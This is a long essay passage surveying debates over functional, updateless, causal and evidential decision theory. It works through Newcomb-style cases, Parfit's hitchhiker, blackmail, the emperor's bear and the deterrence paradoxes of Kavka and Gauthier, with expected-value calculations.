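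Schwarz objects that "depends" could mean several things. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz acknowledges a special reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, though not all, but he thinks this reading is tailored to FDT. MacAskill likewise considers the argument weak unless its defenders can define the class of fair problems and explain why that class matters.

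Adelstein illustrates the difficulty with a predictor who gives people a box containing $1,000,000 if they would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and an empty box if they would take only one. Defenders of FDT may call this unfair, but he says that Newcomb's predictor also fills a box according to how someone would choose.

Adelstein's predictor differs in that he rewards a choice in another problem, but policy-level reasoning can cover both problems at once. Suppose an agent is equally likely to meet either predictor, neither box shows its contents, and both predictors have an error rate of 1%. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem gives her an average of (0.5 × $990,000) + (0.5 × $10,000) = $500,000. Taking both gives her (0.5 × $11,000) + (0.5 × $990,000) = $500,500, so UDT would recommend taking both. Adelstein's predictor is a problem for anyone who thinks that one-boxing always pays,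 but not for an agent who had him in her prior.

Demski thinks we don't need the idea of fairness for problems that we can draw as a single-player game tree. Such a tree can't include a tyrant who checks which theory the player believes, so it can't represent an unfair problem. "UDT gets the most utility" then clearly means that UDT recommends the policy with the highest expected utility according to the prior.

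This removes the vagueness, but it also makes the claim true by definition. Adelstein notes that a causal theorist could equally say that CDT gets the most utility causally, and an evidential theorist that EDT gets the most utility evidentially. The $990,010 is still a good reason to want to be the sort of agent who leaves the $1,000. But to show that such an agent is right to leave it when she sees the million, a defender of FDT has to argue that utility should be measured from the prior.

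### The right disposition and the wrong act

Most critics of FDT readily accept that it is better to be someone who would leave the $1,000. According to Schwarz, decision theorists have long accepted that being irrational would sometimes be better. A commenter on his blog suggested in 2020 that it is better only if others think you are irrational. Schwarz answered that with a good predictor it can also be better to really be irrational, and to have always been so, because the predictor would then very likely have put the million in the box. Adelstein finds nothing paradoxical in this, since unwise people will be richer if somebody rewards unwise choices.

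MacAskill develops this into a general theory. Moral philosophers evaluate motives, characters and sets of rules as well as acts. A theory can evaluate acts directly, by their own results, or indirectly, by whether they conform to something else that has good results. Rule-consequentialists evaluate acts indirectly. They call an act right if it follows the best rules, even when breaking them would do more good. MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly do the same, by asking which procedure is best for an agent to run and then judging her acts by whether they conform to it. CDT and EDT evaluate acts directly, so he finds it odd to treat them and FDT as rivals.

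MacAskill's own proposal, global causal decision theory, evaluates acts, dispositions and everything else directly. He applies it to the prisoner's dilemma, which includes the case of the identical prisoners. It can be right to confess and also right to be the kind of person who stays silent, for instance if other people can tell what kind of person you are and treat you accordingly. In the transparent boxes, the right disposition to have before the forecast is to leave the $1,000, and the right act afterwards is to take it. Someone with that disposition will leave the money, so a rational disposition produces an irrational act. MacAskill doesn't call this "rational irrationality", a phrase associated with Derek Parfit, because no single thing is both rational and irrational.

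Schmied objects that global causal decision theory doesn't help an agent who meets an unforeseen problem. Suppose the laws of nature guaranteed from the start that the coin in Nesov's bet would land tails. Someone who first hears of the bet after the toss knows that heads was never possible. If she evaluates her dispositions with that knowledge, being willing to pay has no advantage, so it isn't even the right disposition according to the theory. UDT still recommends paying if her prior treats heads and tails as equally likely.

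Schmied's alternative, commitment theory, separates the questions differently. Decision theory deals with which choices are rational, while commitment theory deals with when and how people should bind their future selves to choose irrationally. Researchers in commitment theory would work out what the general commitment he proposes covers. Schmied says the result agrees with FDT in practice. He quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, who thinks much of the disagreement between academic decision theorists and LessWrong is about what the subject is for and what words like "right" mean.

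Whether people can really bind themselves like this is a psychological question. Schmied compares it to telling yourself in the evening to get up early, which sometimes works. In Schmied's version of Bomb, Right holds a glitter bomb. A reader replied with a different ending, in which the agent sees the real bomb and concludes that the predictor must have known her commitment was too weak. She takes Right and spends a week cleaning up glitter.

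Her inference is sound. Suppose she had been 99.9999% sure that her commitment would hold. The predictor plants a bomb once in a trillion trillion times if the commitment will hold, and practically always if it won't. When she sees the bomb, the odds are then about 10¹⁸ to one that she will take Right. She is still bound by the commitment, but a person who sees the bomb has almost certainly failed to do what commitment theory requires.

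Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, commented that it would be a mistake to concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational until we have ruled out a more elegant account, on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that one could also speak of two sides of rationality, one concerned with decisions and the other with commitments. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, his introduction to a series of posts, he presents commitment theory as only a starting point. He says that the full version of LessWrong's decision theory needs metaphysical claims, which he goes on to defend.

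Demski thinks global causal decision theory leaves the conflict between levels in place, because it gives up the connection he wants between the best procedure, the best policy and the best acts. According to the theory, it was best for an agent in front of the full box to be someone who would leave the $1,000, but she should now take the money. If she reliably performs the acts the theory recommends, the predictor will nearly always have left the big box empty.

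MacAskill's defender can answer that the verdicts don't contradict each other, because one is about the act and the other is about the disposition. If an eccentric millionaire pays people to believe that seven is even, the belief becomes profitable, but seven is still odd. The comparison isn't perfect, since beliefs are judged by whether they are true, whereas decision theory judges both acts and dispositions by how well they serve the agent's aims. But acts and dispositions can serve those aims differently because they have different effects. The agent's disposition influenced what the predictor put in the box, and taking the $1,000 won't change what is there. Demski needs to give a reason to judge the act by what the disposition achieved.

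## Parfit's hitchhiker and the sleeper: paying for a benefit already received

Some philosophers who would take both transparent boxes think they ought to pay a driver who has saved their life, although the two problems have the same structure. Derek Parfit imagined a self-interested traveller, unable to lie, whose car breaks down in a desert. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers to take her to town if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. An agent who knows what she will do in town can sincerely promise to pay only if she will, so by judging her sincerity the driver is in effect predicting whether she will pay.

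Yudkowsky and Soares count dying as a loss of $1 million. At $10 million, the figure used for Bomb, the two policies have these expected losses:

- Pay in town: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,990
- Refuse in town: 0.99 × $10,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $9,900,000

Nearly all of the payer's loss comes from the one time in a hundred when the driver wrongly takes her for a liar and leaves her behind. Policy-level reasoning recommends paying, and would do so even if the driver's accuracy were barely above 50%. At 99% accuracy, it would recommend paying any price up to about $9.9 million.

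Once in town, a CDT agent keeps her $1,000 because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent also keeps hers, because she already knows she was rescued, and paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. If these agents can foresee in the desert what they will do, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind. Either would sign an enforceable contract to pay if offered one.

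An EDT agent would also benefit from a blindfold, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out for the transparent boxes. Suppose the hitchhiker had to authorise the payment without knowing whether she was in town or still in the desert. Authorising it would be good evidence that she was in town, so she would do it, and a driver who foresaw this would probably rescue her. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that an agent can expect to lose by learning more about her situation. But the information harms her only because the driver predicts what she would do with it, and this can happen to anyone. For example, a witness to a robbery is safer if the robbers know that she didn't see their faces.

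### The lesson of Bomb, reversed

In town, the agent is certain that paying will cost her $1,000 and that refusing will cost her nothing. Guaranteed Payoffs therefore requires her to refuse, and a driver who can tell that she obeys the principle will probably let her die. In Bomb, the principle keeps people alive and FDT occasionally kills them. Suppose that a million followers of each rule face Bomb with a predictor who errs once in a million times, and another million of each face the driver:

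| Case | Followers of the best policy | Followers of Guaranteed Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | About 1 burns to death | Nobody dies, and nearly all pay $100 |
| Hitchhiker | About 10,000 die in the desert | About 990,000 die in the desert |

So a critic can't reject FDT for being dangerous to follow, because the critic's own principle is far more dangerous in the desert. The critic must instead object that the agent in Bomb kills herself when she can see a way to live. Followers of Guaranteed Payoffs never do that. They die because the driver leaves them in the desert, and the few who reach town choose well by their own standards when they refuse to pay. MacAskill would add that being disposed to pay can be right even if paying is the wrong act.

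One commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* asked whether someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs could make credible promises at all. Another said such a person lacks a capability, like a government that nobody will sign a treaty with because it will break the treaty as soon as that becomes convenient. This is overstated for ordinary promises, since courts and reputations usually make breaking a promise worse for the person than keeping it. But the person does lack the capability when nobody can punish her and the other party can tell what she will do, as in Parfit's hitchhiker.

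A third commenter made the driver a perfect predictor. An agent who would refuse to pay then never reaches town, so refusing there is impossible in the way that Soares describes, and every agent who would pay gets home for $1,000. Making the predictor perfect in Bomb removes the only situation in which following FDT is fatal, whereas followers of FDT still have to pay the perfect driver every time.

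### What the payer is paying for

Yudkowsky and Soares call paying the driver "precisely equivalent" to leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box. In both problems, the agent receives something very valuable only if a predictor forecasts that she will afterwards give up $1,000 she could have kept. They suggest that people judge the cases differently because one description makes the money in the box vivid and the other makes death in the desert vivid. The hitchhiker's "moral overtones" may also explain the difference, since someone who refuses to pay betrays the person who saved her life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

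But a promise changes the payoffs if the agent cares about keeping it. If cheating the driver would trouble her more than losing $1,000, paying has the better consequences for her even once she is in town, so CDT, EDT and Guaranteed Payoffs all recommend it. The case supports policy-level reasoning only if she cares about neither the driver nor keeping her word.

She also heard the terms before she got into the car, so unlike Nesov's agent, she could have resolved to pay. A resolute chooser in McClennen's sense would carry out that resolution. A test that the philosopher David Gauthier later proposed also supports paying.

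In a harsher version, the driver finds the agent unconscious, examines her brain, and takes her to hospital only after forecasting that she will burn $1,000 of her own money when she wakes and hears the story. She has promised nothing, and nobody will receive the money. Armstrong mentioned a similar situation in a comment on MacAskill's post. He thought that an agent in Bomb who knows that nobody simulated her should take Right, and compared her to someone "waking up in the middle" of the hitchhiker case, after the driver has decided to save her. The comparison suggests that such a person needn't pay. By policy-level reasoning, that is correct if the driver's decision had nothing to do with what she would do on waking. But if the driver based the decision on a forecast of what she would do, the expected losses are still $100,990 for burning the money and $9.9 million for keeping it, so UDT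 recommends burning it.

### The sleeper

Adelstein's June 2026 post describes a more gruesome case with the same structure. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you and forecasts, with 99.9% accuracy, whether you will painfully cut off your leg thirty years after waking, for no benefit. He wakes you only if he forecasts that you will cut it off. Waking is very good for you.

Suppose, for illustration, that waking is worth $10 million to the agent and losing the leg would cost her $1 million. The policies have these expected values:

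- Cut off the leg: 0.999 × ($10,000,000 − $1,000,000) = $8,991,000
- Keep the leg: 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $10,000

Cutting is the better policy unless losing the leg would take away about 99.9% of the value of waking. As in Bomb, she can't plan to back out at the last moment, because the predictor forecasts what she will do in the end.

Adelstein replies that when the time comes to cut off her leg, she has been awake for thirty years, so the probability that she is awake is already 100% and cutting off her leg can't raise it. CDT and EDT also recommend keeping the leg. For an EDT agent, keeping it would be evidence that the predictor had made a mistake about her, which she should be glad to learn.

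In an earlier version, which he used in his debate with Heighn, somebody is very likely to create people who will cut off their legs once they exist. Commenting on *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn objected that the description didn't say that the creator's choice depended on the created person's decision procedure, but accepted FDT's verdict once that was added. The newer version includes this dependence by having the predictor run a simulation. It is also a fairer comparison with the hitchhiker, because a person who already exists and never wakes has lost a great deal, while it is debatable whether a person who is never created has lost anything.

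In a follow-up, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Adelstein remarked that a CDT agent lucky enough to be created anyway does better than an FDT agent, because she has an extra leg. The same is true of the sleepers. Out of a million who would keep the leg, about 1,000 wake and do better than anyone else, but the other 999,000 never wake. Out of a million who would cut it off, about 999,000 wake, and all of them lose a leg.

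Demski defends taking Left in Bomb on the grounds that agents who do so almost never meet the bomb. That defence doesn't apply here, because agents with the recommended policy carry out the harm in 999 cases out of 1,000. But unlike the agent who burns, or the mother who leaves her medicine behind, the sleeper has received the benefit herself. She has had thirty years of waking life, which she almost certainly wouldn't have had if she had been disposed to keep her leg. Adelstein's phrase "for no benefit" is therefore true of the act of giving up her leg, but she did benefit from being disposed to give it up.

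### Can someone pay the driver and keep her leg?

A leg being worth far more than $1,000 doesn't by itself justify treating the cases differently. Many people would accept the trade if they could make it before falling asleep, since people let surgeons amputate a leg to save their life. Policy-level reasoning already recommends paying the driver millions, if that is the price.

The thirty-year delay doesn't help much either. If the driver had agreed to wait thirty years for the money and had forecast whether the hitchhiker would pay then, the hitchhiker would owe her rescue to that forecast just as much.

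A reader of *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* suggested that an FDT agent in effect cares equally about all copies of herself, while a CDT agent cares only about the one she finds herself to be. Wei Dai thought this was a fair point, but noted that UDT lets an agent value some copies more than others, as long as her values don't change with what she observes. The reader had in mind cases such as Bomb, where one copy suffers for the sake of others. The suggestion doesn't fit the sleeper well, because the person who loses the leg is the one who woke up. She would have to keep giving weight to the possibility of never waking, long after she had escaped it.

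The promise is a better reason. The hitchhiker gave her word to someone who wants the money, while the sleeper agreed to nothing and giving up her leg would benefit nobody. A person can consistently pay the driver because she promised to and still keep her leg. But she would also refuse to burn $1,000 in the hospital, so her willingness to pay the driver doesn't support policy-level reasoning. Someone who would burn the money because agents who would do so are the ones who get rescued can't appeal to the promise to justify keeping her leg when the predictor requires a leg instead.

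### A fatal price

Suppose the predictor wakes the agent only if he predicts that she will drink a cup of poison thirty years later. If she doesn't drink it, she can expect to live another thirty years. Assume that every year awake is equally valuable. On average, a policy of drinking gives her 0.999 × 30 years, or just under thirty, while a policy of refusing gives her 0.001 × 60 years, or about 22 days.

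Policy-level reasoning recommends drinking, and would do so whenever the predictor allowed her more than about 22 days before she had to drink. Drinking means certain death, and nearly every agent who follows this recommendation has to drink, compared with only one in a hundred in the earlier poison case.

Some people leave the $1,000 in the transparent box but refuse to burn in Bomb, because they think an agent should accept a loss only if the forecast has benefited her. By this standard, the agent here should drink the poison, since the forecast has given her thirty years of life, more than she could have expected from any other policy. Yet if she pours the poison away, she gains thirty more years and loses none of those she has had. Anyone who thinks she should pour it away has to accept that benefiting from a disposition isn't enough reason to act on it. The hitchhiker may still have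 to pay because she promised to, but not merely because her payment was predicted.

### Predicting the theory instead of the person

D, a commenter on Schwarz's blog, proposed a similar case without the gratitude and with a much smaller sum. In Schwarz's tidied version, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday, which in D's original he has earned by walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back and convinces him that, before paying him, she read the FDT paper and worked out whether FDT would tell him to return the $9. She concluded that it would, and was so amused that she gave him the full $20. If she had concluded that it wouldn't, she would have given him only $10. Fred ends up with $11 if FDT recommends returning the money and $10 if it doesn't, so FDT recommends returning it.

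Fred has promised nothing and owes Alice nothing, so returning the money looks sillier than paying the driver. More importantly, Alice examined a theory, whereas the driver examined the hitchhiker. Under D, she need not know which theory Fred follows. If he follows CDT, she still gives him $20 on Monday, and he keeps it all on Friday.

Schwarz's case Procreation raises the stakes from $9 to a happy life. A man is wondering whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather be miserable than not exist.

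The verdict depends on how strong that reason is. Suppose that a happy childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life with children 40, and not existing 0. (Some philosophers doubt that one can compare a life with never existing at all, but Schwarz's man does so.) Let *c* be the prior probability that his father faced the choice and followed FDT, and assume that otherwise his father would have had him anyway. The FDT agent compares two suppositions:

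- FDT recommends having children: he exists and is miserable, which is worth 40.
- FDT recommends having none: he exists and is happy with probability 1 − *c*, which is worth (1 − *c*) × 100.

FDT therefore recommends having children if *c* is above 60%. If the miserable life were worth 90, it would do so for any *c* above 10%. CDT and EDT recommend having none, because he already exists and can have the life worth 100.

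### The regress reply

In January 2019 a commenter, whom Schwarz calls artifax, argued that no FDT agent could face this problem. If the man has children because his father would have reasoned in the same way, then the father, whom having children also made miserable, must have had them because of how the grandfather would have reasoned, and so on back through the generations. The line has to start with an ancestor whose existence didn't depend on FDT. That ancestor had no reason to accept misery, so he would have had no children, and none of his descendants would exist.

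A second commenter, James, made a shorter version of the argument in 2022. The son's reason for having children is that his own existence is at stake, but the father, as the case is described, has no such reason. The father would therefore have refrained unless his choice differed in some way, and James thought any such difference would break the link between the two decisions.

Schwarz answered artifax that he had never meant the link to be certain, so nothing in the case is impossible. He told James that the man only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, which doesn't imply that his father did. This seems to be enough to avoid a contradiction. Suppose that everyone in the family has the same evidence about their father, and that the evidence happens to mislead the first ancestor. He falsely believes that his father faced the choice, reasons like all the others, and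 has children.

Artifax also claimed that FDT does better when the link is merely probable, since it makes nonexistence less likely. Schwarz replied that he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation. FDT does better on total value but much worse on the average for people who exist. Over ten generations of the family, it produces ten miserable lives worth 400 in total, whereas there would have been one happy life worth 100 if the first ancestor had followed CDT.

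Heighn called the comparison unfair, because people are punished for following FDT in a problem where the father follows FDT. A commenter on Schwarz's blog likewise argued in 2022 that an FDT agent is choosing between misery and nonexistence, while a CDT agent is choosing between misery and happiness. But the commenter's description is true only if the father's theory changes along with the son's. If two brothers have the same FDT-following father, both exist, and the one who follows FDT has children and is miserable, while the one who follows CDT has none and is happy.

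Heighn's parody has a similar flaw. The father in it follows CDT, and Heighn says that sons who follow FDT live happily while sons who follow CDT don't exist. But a father who follows CDT would not have children, whatever theory they would follow, so neither son would exist if the father faced this choice.

### Whose policy is it?

The two brothers show how Procreation differs from Parfit's hitchhiker. If the hitchhiker changed her disposition before the driver arrived, the driver's forecast would change too, so even a CDT agent in the desert would take a pill that made her pay in town. The son's father never examined him or forecast what he would do, and no pill the son could take would have made his own birth more likely. The argument that people should act as they would have bound themselves to act therefore supports paying the driver but gives the son no reason to have children.

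FDT recommends that the son have children because, as Schwarz puts it, evaluating an act under FDT means supposing that FDT in general recommends it. This supposition changes what everyone who follows FDT would have done, including people who died before the son was born. If he instead supposed only that he was the kind of person who remains childless, his father's choice could stay the same.

A defender might reply, like James, that the father's problem was never quite the same as the son's. The two men had different beliefs and lived at different times, so their decision procedures took in different information. But FDT doesn't specify how much difference makes two decisions independent. Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes a different output for one problem may hold fixed the output for another. If he may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different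 act in a different problem. If he may, and any small difference makes the problems distinct, the son can ignore his father, but he can also ignore most other people who reason as he does.

One can judge policies in advance without accepting this part of FDT. Meacham's cohesive decision theory, combined with causal expected utility, evaluates only the agent's own strategy and its effects. It should recommend paying the driver, whose forecast depends on the hitchhiker's disposition, and remaining childless in Procreation. It would still recommend that the sleeper cut off her leg, and that she drink the poison if waking required it.

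## Threats that have failed: blackmail, deterrence and the bear

The driver in the desert rescues people who would pay him afterwards. A blackmailer who can predict his victims also looks for people who would pay, since he gains nothing by threatening someone who would refuse and let him carry out the threat. So being willing to accept a disaster protects a person from being threatened with it. Occasionally the blackmailer misjudges such a person and threatens her, and she must either accept the disaster or back down.

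Schwarz describes a case of this kind, called Blackmail. The agent has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. She is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage other blackmailers. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz can't see how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed, but he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

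### What refusing costs

Suppose that ruin is as bad for her as losing $1 million. If the blackmailer's error rate is *e*, a policy of refusing loses an average of *e* × $1,000,000, and a policy of paying loses an average of (1 − *e*) × $1. The calculation has the same form as in Bomb. Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases. If he is right 99% of the time, refusing loses $10,000 on average and paying loses 99 cents, so FDT recommends paying.

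James, who also commented on Procreation, pointed this out on Schwarz's blog in 2022 and called it a major mistake in the original post. Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying if the blackmailer is fallible enough. But he replied that a blackmailer could be fallible and still reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing, which is enough for his example. Schwarz is right, because if the blackmailer makes a mistake once in ten million cases, refusing loses 10 cents on average and paying loses almost $1. An FDT agent threatened by mistake would then refuse to pay $1 and be ruined.

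The size of the demand also matters:

| Demand | Refusing is the better policy if the error rate is below |
|---|---|
| $1 | 1 in 1,000,001 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 101 |
| $500,000 | 1 in 3 |

Refusing a demand for $1 looks ridiculous, but FDT will seldom recommend refusing a demand that small. Larger demands make the act-level theories, CDT and EDT, look bad, because an agent who follows either one will pay anything up to $1 million once she has been threatened. A blackmailer who foresees this can demand nearly that much. If he demands $900,000 and errs 1% of the time, a policy of paying costs $891,000 on average and a policy of refusing costs $10,000.

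Schwarz also makes a more technical objection. FDT favours refusing because of what happens in worlds where nobody blackmails the agent, and in those worlds she doesn't refuse anything. But it is trivially true that if she refused, she would refuse, so those worlds can't show what would happen if she did. He concludes that defenders of FDT should stop describing it as a view about what would happen if the agent performed an act. This is good advice, but it does little to weaken policy-level reasoning, since someone can have a policy of refusing blackmail without ever being blackmailed.

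### The bear

In another thought experiment, the agent risks her life to save it, rather than risking ruin to save money as in Blackmail. An emperor enjoys watching his pet bear chase and kill prisoners. Prisoners who stand still spoil the bear's training, so he sets it only on those he predicts will run. He makes these predictions from their faces, with 99% accuracy. The agent shouts that she will stand still and bare her throat. The emperor studies her face, tells her that she won't, adds that he would have let her go if what she said were true, and opens the cage.

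Suppose that she has a 10% chance of escaping if she runs, and none if she stands still. The policies then carry these risks:

- Stand still: the emperor releases the bear 1% of the time, and it kills her. Her risk of death is 1%.
- Run: the emperor releases the bear 99% of the time, and it catches her in 90% of those cases. Her risk of death is about 89%.

Policy-level reasoning recommends standing still, even if the emperor is wrong up to 47% of the time. This policy gives her the best chance of survival, so nobody can object that she is dying for a trivial sum. But CDT and EDT recommend running, since the bear is already loose. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't strictly apply, because she can't be certain how running will turn out. The principle is hardly needed, though, since standing still can't turn out better than running.

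Policy-level reasoning would tell her to stand still even if her chance of escaping the bear were 98% rather than 10%. Running would then carry a risk of death of 0.99 × 2%, or nearly 2%, which is still about twice the risk of standing still.

The open cage is also evidence that she will run. If she was 90% sure beforehand that she would stand still, the emperor's verdict should make her about 92% sure that she will run. This doesn't settle what she ought to do, but it suggests that intending to stand still is harder than shouting that she will.

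### Intending what you would have no reason to do

Long before anyone proposed FDT, philosophers used nuclear deterrence to ask whether a rational person could have such an intention. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate. Spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might end the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

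Suppose an attack on a country would kill 100 million people and the country's retaliation would kill another 100 million. The chance of an attack is 50% if the country doesn't intend to retaliate and 1% if it does. The expected number of deaths is 50 million without the intention and 2 million with it. But after an attack, retaliating would kill 100 million more people and save nobody.

Kavka draws three paradoxes from situations like this. The first is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Most moralists have assumed the opposite, because an intention usually matters only through the act it leads to. An intention to retaliate has effects of its own, since it influences the enemy, and if it works the occasion for carrying it out never arises. Kavka calls such intentions self-stultifying. A nation can want to have one without wanting at all to do what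 it intends. (David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, adds that forming the intention might be wrong for independent reasons, for instance because it is too risky.)

The second paradox is that a rational and good person can't form the intention to retaliate, even though it would be right to form it. A vengeful person could, but a rational intention has to rest on the person's reasons for the act, and a good person knows that her reasons are conclusively against retaliating. She can pledge to retaliate, but that is only trying to form the intention.

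The third paradox is that a good person may have a duty to corrupt herself. Kavka notes that strategists had considered putting vengeful people or automatic machines in charge of retaliation. A future self with worse values would serve the same purpose. The good person might enter a programme of re-education, as a lazy student enrols at a demanding college and hopes to pick up the other students' habits. Kavka suspects that we would most admire someone who sincerely tried to corrupt herself and failed.

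Kavka's paradoxes are about morality, but he thinks the second also applies to self-interest. A small country can deter a large one if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even suicidally. He calls this disposition rational in one sense, because having it serves the country's aims, and irrational in another, because it is a disposition to act against the balance of reasons. The prisoner's intention to stand still is rational and irrational in the same two senses. If Kavka is right, she can't acquire that intention just by seeing that it would be useful, and an honest CDT agent who shouts at the emperor will fail to convince him.

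### Gauthier's first answer

David Gauthier argued, in a 1984 article on deterrence and in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986), that carrying out the intention could be rational too. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) summarises his theory in two rules. An intention is rational if adopting it maximises the agent's expected utility. An act is rational if adopting the intention to do it maximised her expected utility.

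The second rule makes retaliation rational after a failed threat. It also requires the prisoner to stand still, and the victim of a sufficiently accurate blackmailer to accept ruin, provided each had formed the intention beforehand. This is very close to what FDT recommends. Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, complained that they mentioned neither Gauthier's book nor Justin Fisher's similar proposal, disposition-based decision theory.

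Derek Parfit rejected Gauthier's second rule. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and again in his essay "Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality", he argued that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that will make you act irrationally. Suppose you make yourself into someone who ignores threats, because such people are seldom threatened. Someone then threatens to set off an explosion that would kill you both. By Gauthier's rule, it would be rational to ignore him and die. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, even if it had been sensible to become someone who would do it.

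Gauthier (1994), *Assure and Threaten*, discusses an opponent of this kind, who Gauthier remarks might be Parfit. The opponent argues, as a defender of MacAskill could, that a disposition can be beneficial without making the act rational, just as a belief can be beneficial without being true. Gauthier rejects the comparison. Beliefs can be judged by whether they are true, however anyone arrives at them, but he thinks acts have no such standard beyond the agent's aim that her life go well. A way of deliberating serves that aim partly through the acts it recommends and partly through the acts it makes possible, such as giving a promise that others will believe. So he judges ways of deliberating by all their effects, and calls an act rational if the best way of deliberating would select it.

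He applies this to Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will put $1 million in your bank account at midnight if he then believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions and doesn't care whether you drink it. Kavka thinks drinking it couldn't be rational, since by morning the money is either in your account or not. Gauthier thinks you should drink it. He points out that nearly everyone would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth that releases the toxin at eight, if this were the only way to convince the scholar. Making up your mind to drink is less trouble than that and achieves the same thing.

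This is a good reason to make up your mind, if you can. It doesn't show that drinking is rational once you have the money, because a person strapped to a couch has no choice to make in the morning.

### Gauthier's retreat

In 1994, Gauthier still thought people should drink the toxin, but he no longer thought they should carry out failed threats. *Assure and Threaten* explains the difference with two stories about farmers. In the first, a neighbour will help the agent with her harvest next week if she sincerely assures him that she will help with his a week later. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so she has nothing to lose by breaking her word. In the second, the neighbour plans to stop helping with the upkeep of a lane they share. She threatens to let the lane decay if he stops, although she would rather maintain it alone than have no lane.

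If the assurance works, the agent has to carry it out. If the threat works, she doesn't. She has to carry out the threat only after it has failed, and then she has gained nothing from making it. Gauthier's new test asks her to compare two things when the time comes to act:

1. how well her life will go if she carries out her plan;
2. how well it would have gone if she had never made a plan of that kind.

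An agent should carry out her plan if doing so leaves her at least as well off as she would have been had she never made it, even if abandoning it would now be better still. Otherwise she should do whatever is now best for her. Helping with the harvest passes this test, because the farmer is better off than if both farmers had worked alone. Letting the lane decay fails, because she would still have had a lane if she hadn't made the threat.

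The test also explains why it is rational to keep some bad bargains. If a buyer offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50, she should still pay, so long as it is worth $100 to her, because nobody would deal with a buyer who felt free to back out whenever she realised she had offered too much. But if someone promises to attend an unimportant meeting, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for a vital interview, she may break her promise, since she would have done better to promise nothing.

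Gauthier changed his mind because of what an agent learns when a threat fails. She made the threat believing it was her best course. She may have expected it to fail, if success was valuable enough to justify the risk. Once it fails, she knows that making it has left her worse off, and she disregards that knowledge if she carries it out. An agent whose assurance succeeds does not learn that giving it left her worse off. Critics of FDT give a similar reason for taking Right in Bomb, although Gauthier, unlike them, would still pay the driver who rescued him.

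### Applying the test

Suppose the victim in Blackmail had resolved never to pay, but has been blackmailed anyway. Without that resolution, she would almost certainly have been blackmailed and lost $1. If she keeps to it now, she will lose $1 million, which is worse, so by Gauthier's test she should pay. If the prisoner had never planned to stand still, she would probably have had to run from the bear, but her chance of survival would have been about 11% (a 1% chance that the emperor would wrongly have let her go, plus a 10% chance of escape in the other 99% of cases). If she stands still now, her chance is zero, so she should run.

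These are the answers that CDT and EDT give, and most people will find them sensible. But they cause trouble earlier, when the prisoner faces the emperor. Gauthier, like Kavka, holds that a rational agent can't sincerely intend something that she knows she will have no good reason to do. If the prisoner understands the test, she already knows that she would run. The emperor sees this in her face, and about 89 of every hundred such prisoners die. Gauthier accepts results of this kind, conceding that his theory can prevent people from making threats that would have saved them from serious misfortune. He considers going back to his earlier view, but an agent who carried out a disastrous threat would also knowingly defeat her own aim. He concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent's life will go best as judged from every point in time.

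The same difficulty affects risky promises. In one of Gauthier's examples, cooperating with a neighbour has a 0.8 chance of being worth 8 to the agent and is otherwise worth nothing, while working alone is worth 5. Her expected value from cooperating is 6.4, so she would like to promise her help. But if cooperating turns out to be worth nothing to her, the test will release her from the promise. If the neighbour accepts her offer, he gets 10 if she helps him and nothing if she doesn't. Since there is a 0.8 chance that she will help, her promise is worth 8 to him. He can get 9 by working alone, so he turns her down. MacIntosh observes that such an offer looks like an assurance but has the structure of a threat, because she may have to carry it out after it has left her worse off.

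Gauthier still justifies carrying out some failed threats by applying the test to general policies. A firm might retaliate whenever a competitor cuts its prices. One act of retaliation may cost more than it gains, but if the policy has prevented enough price cuts, the firm is still better off than if it had never adopted the policy, and it should retaliate. The same could be true of a woman who refuses all blackmail. Suppose blackmailers keep finding embarrassing photographs of her, each of which would cost her $5,000 if published, and demand $1,000 each time. If her policy has already spared her six demands, she can let one photograph appear and still be $1,000 ahead.

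Gauthier rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, which, if they failed, would bring a disaster on the agent too great for the other benefits of her policy to outweigh. Refusing the $1 demand is apocalyptic in this sense unless the policy has spared her about a million such demands. Nuclear retaliation is a clearer example.

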